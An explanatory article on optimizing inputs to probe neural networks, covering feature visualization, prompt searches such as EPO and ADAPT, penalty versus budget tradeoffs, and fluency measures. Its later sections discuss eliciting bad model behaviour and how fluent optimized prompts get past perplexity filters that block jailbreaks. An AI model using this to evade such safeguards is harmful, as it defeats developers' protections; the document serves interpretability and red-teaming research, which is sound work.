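# Trading off naturalness against strength when optimizing inputs to probe models

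## Optimizing an input to see what a model responds to

Input optimization is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for inputs that make a chosen part of it respond strongly. For example, a researcher might pick one neuron in a network that classifies photographs and run a search that alters an image until the neuron's output stops rising. People use the technique to work out what the parts of a network do, and to find inputs on which a finished model behaves badly. In both uses, an unrestricted search usually ends at a strange input, such as an image of coloured static or a string of word fragments. Restricting the search to plausible images or text gives inputs that a person can make sense of, but they produce a weaker response.

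A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue). Layer after layer multiplies and adds these numbers using stored values called weights, and the final layer outputs more numbers, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Input optimization keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

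An *activation* is the number that one component of the network produces for one input. A *feature* is the neuron, channel, direction in the space of activations, or output score that the researcher is probing. In an image network, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same pattern detector at every position. *Strength* is how much an input raises the quantity the search is maximizing. *Naturalness* is how plausible it is that the model would receive such an input in ordinary use.

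Much recent work on language models probes *latents*, which come from a second network called a sparse autoencoder. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how the autoencoder takes a vector of activations $h$ from one layer of the model, computes a much longer vector $z = f(W_e h + b_e)$, and approximately reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most latents at zero. Language models seem to represent far more things than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, a latent is more likely to track just one, which makes it an attractive target.

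The simplest way to learn what a feature responds to is to run a large collection of real images or texts through the model and keep those with the highest activations, called the feature's *dataset examples*. This is still the standard approach for language models, but it can be unclear which part of an example the feature responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the case of a photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't show whether a neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the inputs that would produce the strongest response. Building an input from scratch by optimization, usually called *feature visualization*, avoids both problems, at least in principle.

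### Gradient ascent on an image

Take a network that accepts colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, as the one in Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, does. To the network, an image is a list of 154,587 numbers. The search then goes like this:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen feature.
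3. Work backwards through the calculation to find, for each of the 154,587 numbers, how fast the activation would rise if that number went up a little. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the procedure for computing it, backpropagation, is the one that training uses.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation passes some threshold or the allotted steps run out.

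In symbols, with step size $\epsilon$, each round applies

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Suppose the slope for one pixel's red value is 0.4 and the step size is 0.1. The red value goes up by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and that change alone should raise the activation by about 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. This increase is small, but every other value in the image changes at the same time, each in the direction that raises the activation.

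Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method as *activation maximization* in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with small inputs: handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. Even in this first version, they restricted the search by rescaling the image after each step to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset. Without this restriction, a search can often raise an activation just by making the values larger. To their surprise, nine random starting images mostly led to roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the patterns no longer agreed, and the researchers doubted that they could keep finding a simple picture of each neuron as images grew.

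Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a full-scale classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs (1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories). For a category $c$ with score $S_c(I)$ on image $I$, they looked for the image that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2.$$

The second term is a *regularizer*, an addition to the objective that favours more natural inputs. This one penalizes large pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting pictures are odd collages with recognizable dog faces and fox ears. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the category's raw score rather than its final probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of the other categories. Maximizing the probability also gave them less clear images.

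*SALVE* (2025) still uses this method, starting from random noise and running gradient ascent with a few penalties, but the target is now a sparse autoencoder's latent.

### What an unrestricted search finds

The method mostly stops being useful without the penalties. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the typical result as an image "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns", where high-frequency means that values change sharply from one pixel to the next. The image still produces a very high activation.

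Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that networks can classify unrecognizable images with very high confidence. They searched for such images partly by gradient ascent and partly with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that score best. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds of evolution produced unrecognizable images that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool, and evolving images pixel by pixel gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. But when they evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11%, and most of those images were unrecognizable too. The same network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%. So a high confidence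 score doesn't show that an image looks like the class the network assigns it.

Their gradient-ascent runs also give an early measurement of how much confidence falls when images are made more natural. Without a regularizer, confidence quickly passed 99.99%. A penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognizable but lowered average confidence to 98.591%. In odds, that is a drop from roughly ten thousand to one to seventy to one, which the percentages understate because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

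Nguyen and colleagues think static works so well because of how a classifier learns to separate lions from the other 999 categories. It can do this by assigning "lion" a much larger region of possible images than photographs of lions occupy. An image deep inside the larger region can score very well without resembling a lion. This explains unrecognizable images in general, but not why the noise is fine-grained.

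Yosinski and colleagues hypothesize that the noise comes from differences in how strongly first-layer edge detectors activate. In their networks, the five detectors tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five tuned to the finest averaged 5.4. Later layers that combine the two may need larger weights on the weaker, fine-grained signals. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, which would favor fine-grained changes to the image. *Feature Visualization* points to the operations that shrink an image between layers as another likely contributor, because they create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Neither group considered the cause settled.

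### Why text is harder

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but nothing lies between the word "green" and the word "red". Step 4 of the procedure above therefore has no counterpart for text, because one cannot add 0.04 to a word.

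One workaround is to apply gradient ascent to the embeddings, which, unlike words, vary smoothly, and then look up the nearest real words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* and found that the optimized vectors were not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction. The nearest words are therefore not really the input that produced the response.

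A second approach, known as the Gumbel-softmax trick, worked better. It represents each position in the text as a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually forces the blend towards a single word. Poerner and colleagues used it on a small network trained on image captions. For one neuron, the five-word phrase in the captions with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. The optimized phrase, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46, which is a third higher. The optimized phrase is incoherent, but any reader can still tell that the neuron has to do with food.

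The same method did not carry over to BERT, a much larger language model that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten real sentences that most activated a given neuron, so the search only had to improve on a good starting point. The sentences soon became gibberish. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many others ended below where they had started. Bäuerle and Wexler suspected two causes. First, the blending procedure sometimes discarded the best word early and could not recover it, as happened in one example with "hands", the word that activated the neuron most. Second, some neurons responded to a single word, such as "for", but barely to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient could not guide the search toward that word. Later methods that made progress on large language models swap whole tokens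 and use gradients only to decide which swaps to try.

To say how bad gibberish is, one needs a number, and the usual one comes from a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th token given the tokens before it. The *cross-entropy* of the text is the average surprise per token, measured in units called nats, and the *perplexity* is its exponential:

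$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats. Their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.39 nats, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. Low cross-entropy is commonly used as a proxy for *fluency*, the naturalness of text, but it is imperfect because a text that repeats one word over and over also scores low.

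In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) give a baseline for judging such figures. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, average 3.7 nats per token under the language model Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 40 for average text and about 121 for text one standard deviation above the average. They then searched for prompts that activate particular neurons in the same model, varying the weight given to fluency. For one neuron in an early layer, the most fluent prompt they report includes "and other discoursing members held a meeting". Its perplexity is 42, about that of ordinary text, but it produces an activation of −0.05, so the neuron is effectively inactive. A prompt at the other extreme produces an activation of 6.71 and includes "Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright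 Sent". Its perplexity is about 156,520, or 12 nats per token, more than seven standard deviations above the average.

### How much naturalness each purpose needs

An unnatural input can be more informative than a natural one for explaining what causes a component to activate. Poerner and colleagues use grammar as an example. If every caption in a collection is grammatical, the dataset examples will be too, and a neuron can appear sensitive to grammar merely because it was never tested on anything else. One half of their network was trained to predict words and the other to predict what a scene looks like. The optimized phrases for the visual half rarely contained words like "a" or "and", which suggests that those words had little effect on it. The real captions could not have shown this.

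An image of static is little help in understanding how a neuron responds to photographs, which is usually the goal. But Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects that restricting the search to natural-looking images is already partly an interpretation, because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images whether or not that state corresponds to anything in them.

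The other purpose is *elicitation*, which means finding inputs that make a model show a specified behaviour, usually a bad one. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) aim to find the contexts that cause bad behaviour before a model is released, and they argue that these contexts should be fluent. They suggest that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use, are harder to detect, and reveal more about the mechanism behind the behaviour. The first reason is the most persuasive, although a grammatical prompt may still be one that no user would send.

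Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the same standard applies to internal targets. Attackers want fluent prompts partly because some systems block high-perplexity text, but researchers studying a latent don't have to get past such a filter. Cardoso and colleagues add that a search aimed at a behaviour can succeed through several mechanisms inside the model, such as suppressing refusal directions while also disrupting attention, whereas a search aimed at a latent fixes the location in advance. These points seem right, but a prompt can activate the correct latent and still give a poor idea of what it does in ordinary text.

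For elicitation, the importance of naturalness depends largely on who might send the input. If attackers have access to the model, a failure that only gibberish triggers still matters, because they can send gibberish. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will run into a failure has to look at the *deployment distribution*, meaning the inputs users send and how often they send them.

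## The mathematics of trading strength against plausibility

A search for inputs that are both strong and natural needs a rule for how much of one to give up for the other. Let $f(x)$ be the strength of an input $x$, and let $R(x)$ be its cost, a number that rises as the input becomes less natural. For text, the cost might be the total surprise, in nats, that a language model assigns to it. Researchers mostly use one of these rules:

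- Penalty: find the input that maximizes $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of strength worth giving up to save one unit of cost.
- Budget: find the input that maximizes $f(x)$ among those with $R(x) \le b$.
- Reweighted prior: draw inputs at random with probability $p(x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}/Z$. Here $p$ is a *prior*, a probability distribution that says which inputs are plausible before anyone consults the model. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller $\beta$ favours strength more.

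To see how the rules differ, suppose that only four inputs exist:

| Input | Cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 14 | 6 |

All four are on the *Pareto frontier*, because no alternative is better than any of them on strength or naturalness without being worse on the other. Which one to use depends on how much naturalness the researcher needs.

### Why a penalty misses some good inputs

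Under a penalty, A scores $1-4\lambda$, B scores $2-6\lambda$, C scores $5-8\lambda$ and D scores $6-14\lambda$. A wins when $\lambda$ is above 1, C wins when it is between 1/6 and 1, and D wins when it is below 1/6. B never wins, because it would need $\lambda$ to be below 1/2 to beat A and above 3/2 to beat C. A budget of 7 selects B, since only A and B fit within it and B is stronger.

A penalty cannot find B because, on a graph of strength against cost, B lies below the straight line from A to C. At cost 6, the line is at strength 3 and B is at strength 2. A penalty can find only points that do not lie below a line joining two others. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the usual term, *unsupported*, for frontier points like B.

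Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a more extreme case. Their example, restated in terms of strength and cost, has inputs $x$ from 0 to $\pi/2$, with strength $-\cos x$ and cost $\sin x$. Both rise with $x$, so every input is on the frontier. Yet a penalty with weight $\lambda$ returns 0 when $\lambda$ is above 1 and $\pi/2$ when it is below 1, and never anything in between.

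This affects how to read published frontiers. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues ran on Pythia-12B, selects prompts by a penalty, using several values of $\lambda$ at once. The eight prompts they list for the early-layer neuron described above fall on a smoothly flattening curve. The first 2.6 units of activation add about 0.6 nats per token, and the last 0.5 units add 2.8. The flattening is probably real, but a penalty would have produced a curve without dents even if the true frontier had them.

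A budget can find every input on the frontier, including those a penalty misses. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) set out the standard results in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a paper on the computer design of load-bearing structures. Any input that is optimal under a positive penalty is on the frontier, but some frontier inputs are not optimal under any penalty. Every frontier input is, however, optimal under a budget equal to its own cost. A budget can also be impossible to meet, as any budget below 4 would be in the example, where every input has a cost of at least 4.

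Budgets are also harder to build into a gradient-based search. One method is to adjust $\lambda$ as the search runs, raising it when the input is over budget and lowering it when the input is under. If each step found the best input for the current $\lambda$, a budget of 7 would make this procedure swing between C, which exceeds the budget, and A, which leaves part of it unused, without ever settling on B. Ramirez and colleagues got the method to settle on the right answer in their own example, but they had to damp the adjustments.

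A simpler compromise is to penalize only cross-entropy above a threshold. ADAPT, the prompt search by Cardoso and colleagues, lets the user set this threshold. With a threshold of 7, A scores 1, B scores 2, C scores $5-\lambda$ and D scores $6-7\lambda$, so B scores highest whenever the weight $\lambda$ is above 3.

### From a penalty to a probability distribution

The penalty and the reweighted prior are closely related. Let the cost of an input be its surprise under the prior, $R(x) = -\ln p(x)$. The logarithm of its reweighted probability is then

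$$\ln p(x) + \frac{f(x)}{\beta} - \ln Z = \frac{f(x) - \beta R(x)}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

Since $\beta$ and $Z$ are the same for every input, the *mode* (the input with the highest reweighted probability) is the input that maximizes $f(x) - \beta R(x)$. This is the penalty rule with $\lambda = \beta$.

In the example, costs of 4, 6, 8 and 14 correspond to probabilities in the ratio $e^{-4} : e^{-6} : e^{-8} : e^{-14}$. Scaled to add up to 1, the prior gives A 86.7%, B 11.7%, C 1.6% and D 0.004%. The scaling subtracts 3.86 from every cost, which changes no comparison. Reweighting with $\beta = 1$ gives A and C 42.1% each, B 15.5% and D 0.3%, so B turns up in about 15% of draws even though no penalty selects it. With $\beta = 1/2$, C has 94.8% and the others 1.7% each.

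For some targets this distribution has a direct meaning. If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to "volcano", then $\beta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and the result is the distribution of images given that they show a volcano. Nguyen and colleagues base their 2019 survey's account of feature visualization on this reading. If $f$ is 1 when an input triggers a behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the distribution becomes the prior restricted to the triggering inputs, with their relative proportions unchanged. If the prior were the deployment distribution, samples would be the failures that users run into, with the same relative frequencies. An ordinary neuron's activation isn't a log-probability, so the exponential is only a convenient choice there.

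The same distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem, one in which the thing being chosen is a whole distribution $q$ over inputs. The *KL divergence* measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The problem is to maximize the average strength minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Write $q^*$ for the reweighted prior. By its definition, $f(x) = \beta\,[\ln q^*(x) - \ln p(x) + \ln Z]$, and substituting this gives

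$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The second is zero when $q = q^*$ and negative otherwise, so $q^*$ is the unique solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof along these lines. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know $q^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

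With the cost defined as above, the KL divergence equals the average cost under $q$ minus the entropy of $q$, which measures how spread out $q$ is. The problem can therefore be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f(x) - \beta R(x)] + \beta\,\mathrm{Entropy}(q).$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty objective, averaged over draws. The second is a bonus for variety, and it is the only difference between the two methods. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the input that maximizes the penalty objective. In the example with $\beta = 1$, always returning A or always returning C scores 0.86, while the reweighted prior scores 1.72.

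Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that maximizing average strength under a budget, here a limit on the KL divergence, gives a solution of the same form, with $\beta$ set so that the limit is just met. The penalty and the budget gave different results for B when choosing single inputs, but they agree for distributions because distributions can be mixed. Returning A half the time and C half the time gives an average implausibility of 6 and an average strength of 3, which is better than B. This doesn't help someone who needs every input to have an implausibility below 7, since half of the draws would be C.

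### A sample is not the most probable input

In large spaces, the mode can be very different from a typical draw. Suppose the example also included a million inputs, each with cost 16 and strength 1. Each is as strong as A but far less probable, so none would be the optimum under any penalty. Together, though, they are about six times as probable as A, so a sampler would return one of them about six times as often as it returned A.

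Under the simplest prior for images, the most probable image also looks unlike a typical draw. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the penalty on squared pixel values used by Simonyan and colleagues amounts to a Gaussian prior on every pixel. If pixel values are measured from the average image of a dataset, that average is the most probable image, and a draw from the prior looks like the average covered in static. With 154,587 independent values of standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly every draw lies about $393\sigma$ from the mode. The penalty gives smoother pictures than draws from the prior, a sign that the prior describes photographs poorly.

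Nguyen and colleagues express the difference between finding a peak and sampling as a choice of step sizes. Each round of their general procedure moves the image towards higher strength, moves it towards higher prior probability, and adds random noise. The procedure climbs to a peak if the noise is zero, and gives approximate samples from the distribution if the noise is suitable. The earlier paper that proposed the procedure also used it with an image-generating network.

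Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) discuss the same choice in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They consider language models trained to produce text that scores well on some reward. Without a KL term, the ideal model puts all its probability on the single best text, however good the reward is. They also note that a language model's single most likely output is often poor. When probing a feature, the peak is the best example at the chosen exchange rate between strength and plausibility. Samples show the range of plausible inputs that activate the feature, which is usually closer to what a researcher wants to know, but seeing that range takes many draws.

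### Why no value of λ works everywhere

Strength and the penalty have different units. If $f$ is an activation and $R$ is in nats, then $\lambda$ is in activation units per nat, and the size of an activation unit is largely arbitrary. Multiplying one neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the four-input example, this rescaling would move the thresholds for $\lambda$ from 1 and 1/6 to 10 and 5/3.

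The meaning of the weight also depends on how the penalty is defined. EPO penalizes the average surprise per token, whereas $-\ln p(x)$ is the total. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a weight of $\lambda$ on the average therefore corresponds to $\beta = \lambda/n$, so with EPO's 12-token prompts a weight of 6 means $\beta = 0.5$. Some image methods have no explicit weight. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* that blurring the image after every step is equivalent to penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels. The width of the blur then sets the strength of the penalty, as $\lambda$ does in EPO.

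Rescaling helps to some extent. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, could not find one scaling constant that worked across networks, so they divided each component's activation by its maximum on a set of ImageNet photographs and corrected for the size of the image region it covers. They could then use one weight. However, they still needed different weights by depth when they reconstructed images from a layer's activations, and the constant that multiplies the reconstruction error fell from 300 in early layers to 1 in the last ones.

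Even with a perfect common scale, the shape of the frontier would still differ from feature to feature. One feature may respond to ordinary phrases and another only to odd ones, so the same exchange rate can produce very different balances of strength and plausibility. Thompson and colleagues say they have no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance, and Graham and colleagues also vary it over a range. Trial and error can be slow. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty for training a network with half its weights removed.

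### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a much cruder method that avoids the problem of units. It draws $n$ inputs from the prior and keeps the strongest. With $n = 1$, the result is a sample from the prior, and raising $n$ trades naturalness for strength. Collecting the strongest examples from a dataset is effectively best-of-$n$ sampling, with real text or images as the draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one draw is no stronger than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the chance that it is strictly weaker. If no two inputs tie, best-of-$n$ returns $x$ with probability $F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$. For the four inputs this gives:

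| Draws | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 23.9% | 61.2% | 14.8% | 0.04% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 20.1% | 79.5% | 0.4% |

With ten draws, the usual result is B. Getting D even half the time would take about 17,600 draws.

The distance moved from the prior has a limit that depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For ten draws, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.40 nats, and the true divergence in the example is 1.03. Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a case of two equally likely outcomes, where the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without bound as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the draws are unlikely to repeat an input, which is normal for long texts. This means that $n$, unlike $\lambda$, has roughly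 the same meaning for every feature.

A drawback of best-of-$n$ is that it uses only the ranking of strengths, so it would select D no more often if D's strength were 500. In the example, ten draws give an average strength of 2.21, while a reweighted prior at the same KL divergence reaches about 2.75.

Sampling also has sharply diminishing returns. Mroueh shows that if strengths under the prior have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, with spread $\sigma$, the average gain is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This allows at most $3.4\sigma$ for a thousand draws and $5.1\sigma$ for a million. Heavier tails allow larger gains, but sampling can still miss a rare feature. If one text in 100,000 activates a latent, a thousand draws will contain such a text only about 1% of the time. The 12-token gibberish prompt at the far end of EPO's frontier is effectively unreachable by sampling,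 because Pythia-12B would produce it about once in $10^{62}$ attempts.

### The frontier a search actually reaches

With four inputs, one can check them all, but a real search covers a tiny fraction of the possible images or prompts. The frontier it produces is the best of what it found. The true frontier may be better at every point and can't be worse at any. Finding a strong, natural input therefore proves that such inputs exist, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none do.

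Suppose a search on the example finds A, B and D but misses C. Those three points lie on a straight line, along which strength rises by half a unit for each unit of naturalness lost. From that line, a researcher would conclude that reaching a strength of 5 means losing 12 units of naturalness, when the true figure is 8. The apparent tradeoff would partly reflect how bad the search is.

There is good evidence that this happens. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starting prompts. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with cross-entropy below 5. Since the true frontier was the same in every run, most runs must have ended well short of it. Cardoso and colleagues repeatedly ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-swapping search that EPO extends, from the *same* starting prompt. The final activations typically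 differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. Their own method, ADAPT, found a stronger prompt than EPO for 78.6% of 486 latents, but the comparison measured only strength, while EPO divides its search among several fluency levels.

De Weer and colleagues found a related problem in their structural designs. Local optima formed whole local frontiers that crossed one another, and the true frontier consisted of segments from several of them. A search stuck on one local frontier can trace a smooth curve that is partly or entirely inferior, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the search found the true frontier.

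Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, using random directions in the model's activation space as targets. EPO's prompts were stronger when there was no limit on cross-entropy, but the scan did slightly better when they limited EPO to prompts with cross-entropy below 6. The comparison is a little unfair to EPO because they didn't apply the limit to the real text, but it suggests that EPO was missing good prompts in the natural range.

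## How naturalness is measured and how optimizers exploit the measures

Most of the text frontiers described so far use cross-entropy to measure naturalness, so "natural" has meant probable under a language model. The word can also mean realistic to a judge, or likely to turn up in deployment. An input can be natural in one of these senses but not another. A page that repeats one word is highly probable under many language models, but no reader would take it for a real request. A hurried question full of misspellings has low probability, yet users often send such questions. A customer's message with an invented 12-digit order number looks ordinary, although that exact message will almost certainly never arrive.

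The disagreements matter more when an optimizer chooses the inputs. A search tries thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score well, so it tends to find inputs that the measure wrongly rates as natural.

### Text that is too predictable

Low cross-entropy is a sign of fluent text only up to a point. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) compared human writing with the output of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. The human passages had a perplexity of 12.38 under the model, or 2.5 nats per token. Beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, or 0.4 nats per token. About 29% of its passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of the human ones. For most phrases the researchers tried, including random ones, each repeat made the next more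 probable. A search rewarded for low cross-entropy can therefore score well by producing repetitive text.

As with the priors in the previous section, the most probable text is not typical. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a total surprise of 10.5 nats. A typical run has around ten tails and a surprise near 32.5 nats, which is the average surprise, or entropy, of 100 tosses.

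In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that human-like text also has a surprise close to the entropy of natural language. They collected ratings of more than 3,000 stories and summaries written by people and models. Stories whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy got significantly higher ratings than those outside that band. The worst-rated stories were mostly too predictable.

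Cross-entropy can be uncorrelated with fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) studied ways of pushing a model to write about a given subject, some of which alter its internal activations. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. One output that only repeats that carrots are carrots has a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has a perplexity of 50.31.

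A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. It worked because the typical failure was repetition. It would be a poor target for an optimizer, since a list of unrelated words with no repeats gets a perfect score.

### An accepted range

In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues deal with repetition by setting both a lower and an upper limit on cross-entropy. For each method, they report the strongest input between 3 and 9 nats per token (a perplexity of about 20 to 8,100), a range they chose to match human-written text.

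The limits are rough. By the earlier Pile baseline, a lower limit of 3 would exclude about a quarter of ordinary passages if the scores follow a bell curve, and the upper limit is nearly five standard deviations above the average. The human passages in the GPT-2 experiment averaged 2.5 nats, which is below the lower limit and so would count as too predictable. These comparisons are inexact because ContextBench uses other models, but they suggest that a range chosen for one model and text length will not suit all others.

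Graham and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with human judgments of fluency, using a task in which each method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. Five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, so sentences with lower cross-entropy almost always got higher ratings.

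This is compatible with the correlation of 0 that Macocco and colleagues found, because the two groups studied different failures. Searches that swap tokens mostly fail by producing gibberish, which has high cross-entropy. Altering a model's activations often makes it repeat itself, which lowers cross-entropy. The 0.94 correlation is good evidence that cross-entropy detects gibberish, but it provides little evidence about the lower limit, because a sample with much repetitive text would be unlikely to produce such a high correlation.

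A search can also find a useless input that satisfies the fluency limit. In one story, adding "however" after "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system" changed the probable next word from "secure" to "vulnerable". Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand and found that EPO had simply inserted the target word in eight. They suggest banning the target word during the search, which would stop the crudest of these edits. A better measure of fluency wouldn't help, because the inserted word can fit its context well.

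### The score depends on the model that computes it

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used several language models to score the same real messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Scoring model | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 98.29 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, after instruction training | 26.19 | 3.3 |
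| UserLM-8b, trained on users' messages | 5.60 | 1.7 |

All three models have the same size and design. For a 40-token request, the gap between the first and the last adds up to about 115 nats, which makes the request roughly $10^{50}$ times as probable under UserLM-8b as under the other. A prompt's cross-entropy of, say, 4 nats therefore means little without the name of the scoring model. The model's training data also matters, because general web text is a poor guide to what people type into a chat window.

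Low perplexity under a single model also doesn't guarantee that the model's prediction is correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a language model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but that still has very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show that a search would find such sequences.

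### Word-pair counts and perplexity filters

One way to avoid relying on a neural network is to count. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. This is a bigram model, the simplest n-gram model that takes any context into account. It estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

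$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is a count. (They add one to the count of each pair so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero.) If "order" occurred a million times and "order number" 20,000 times, "number" would have a probability of 2% after "order", or a surprise of 3.9 nats.

A bigram model's score for a prompt is the same whichever model a researcher is probing, and computing it takes only a table lookup. Anyone can also see which pair of tokens made the prompt look strange. But the bigram model scores only neighbouring tokens, so a string of common pairs scores well even if it makes no sense as a whole.

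Developers use scores like these in *perplexity filters*, which block prompts above a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes an early filter with a threshold near 1,000, or 6.9 nats per token. Its designers had found that nearly 90% of the strings produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored above this threshold. The filter relies on harmful prompts being statistically unusual. But fluent adversarial prompts overlap with ordinary text on perplexity (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*), so no threshold cleanly separates the two.

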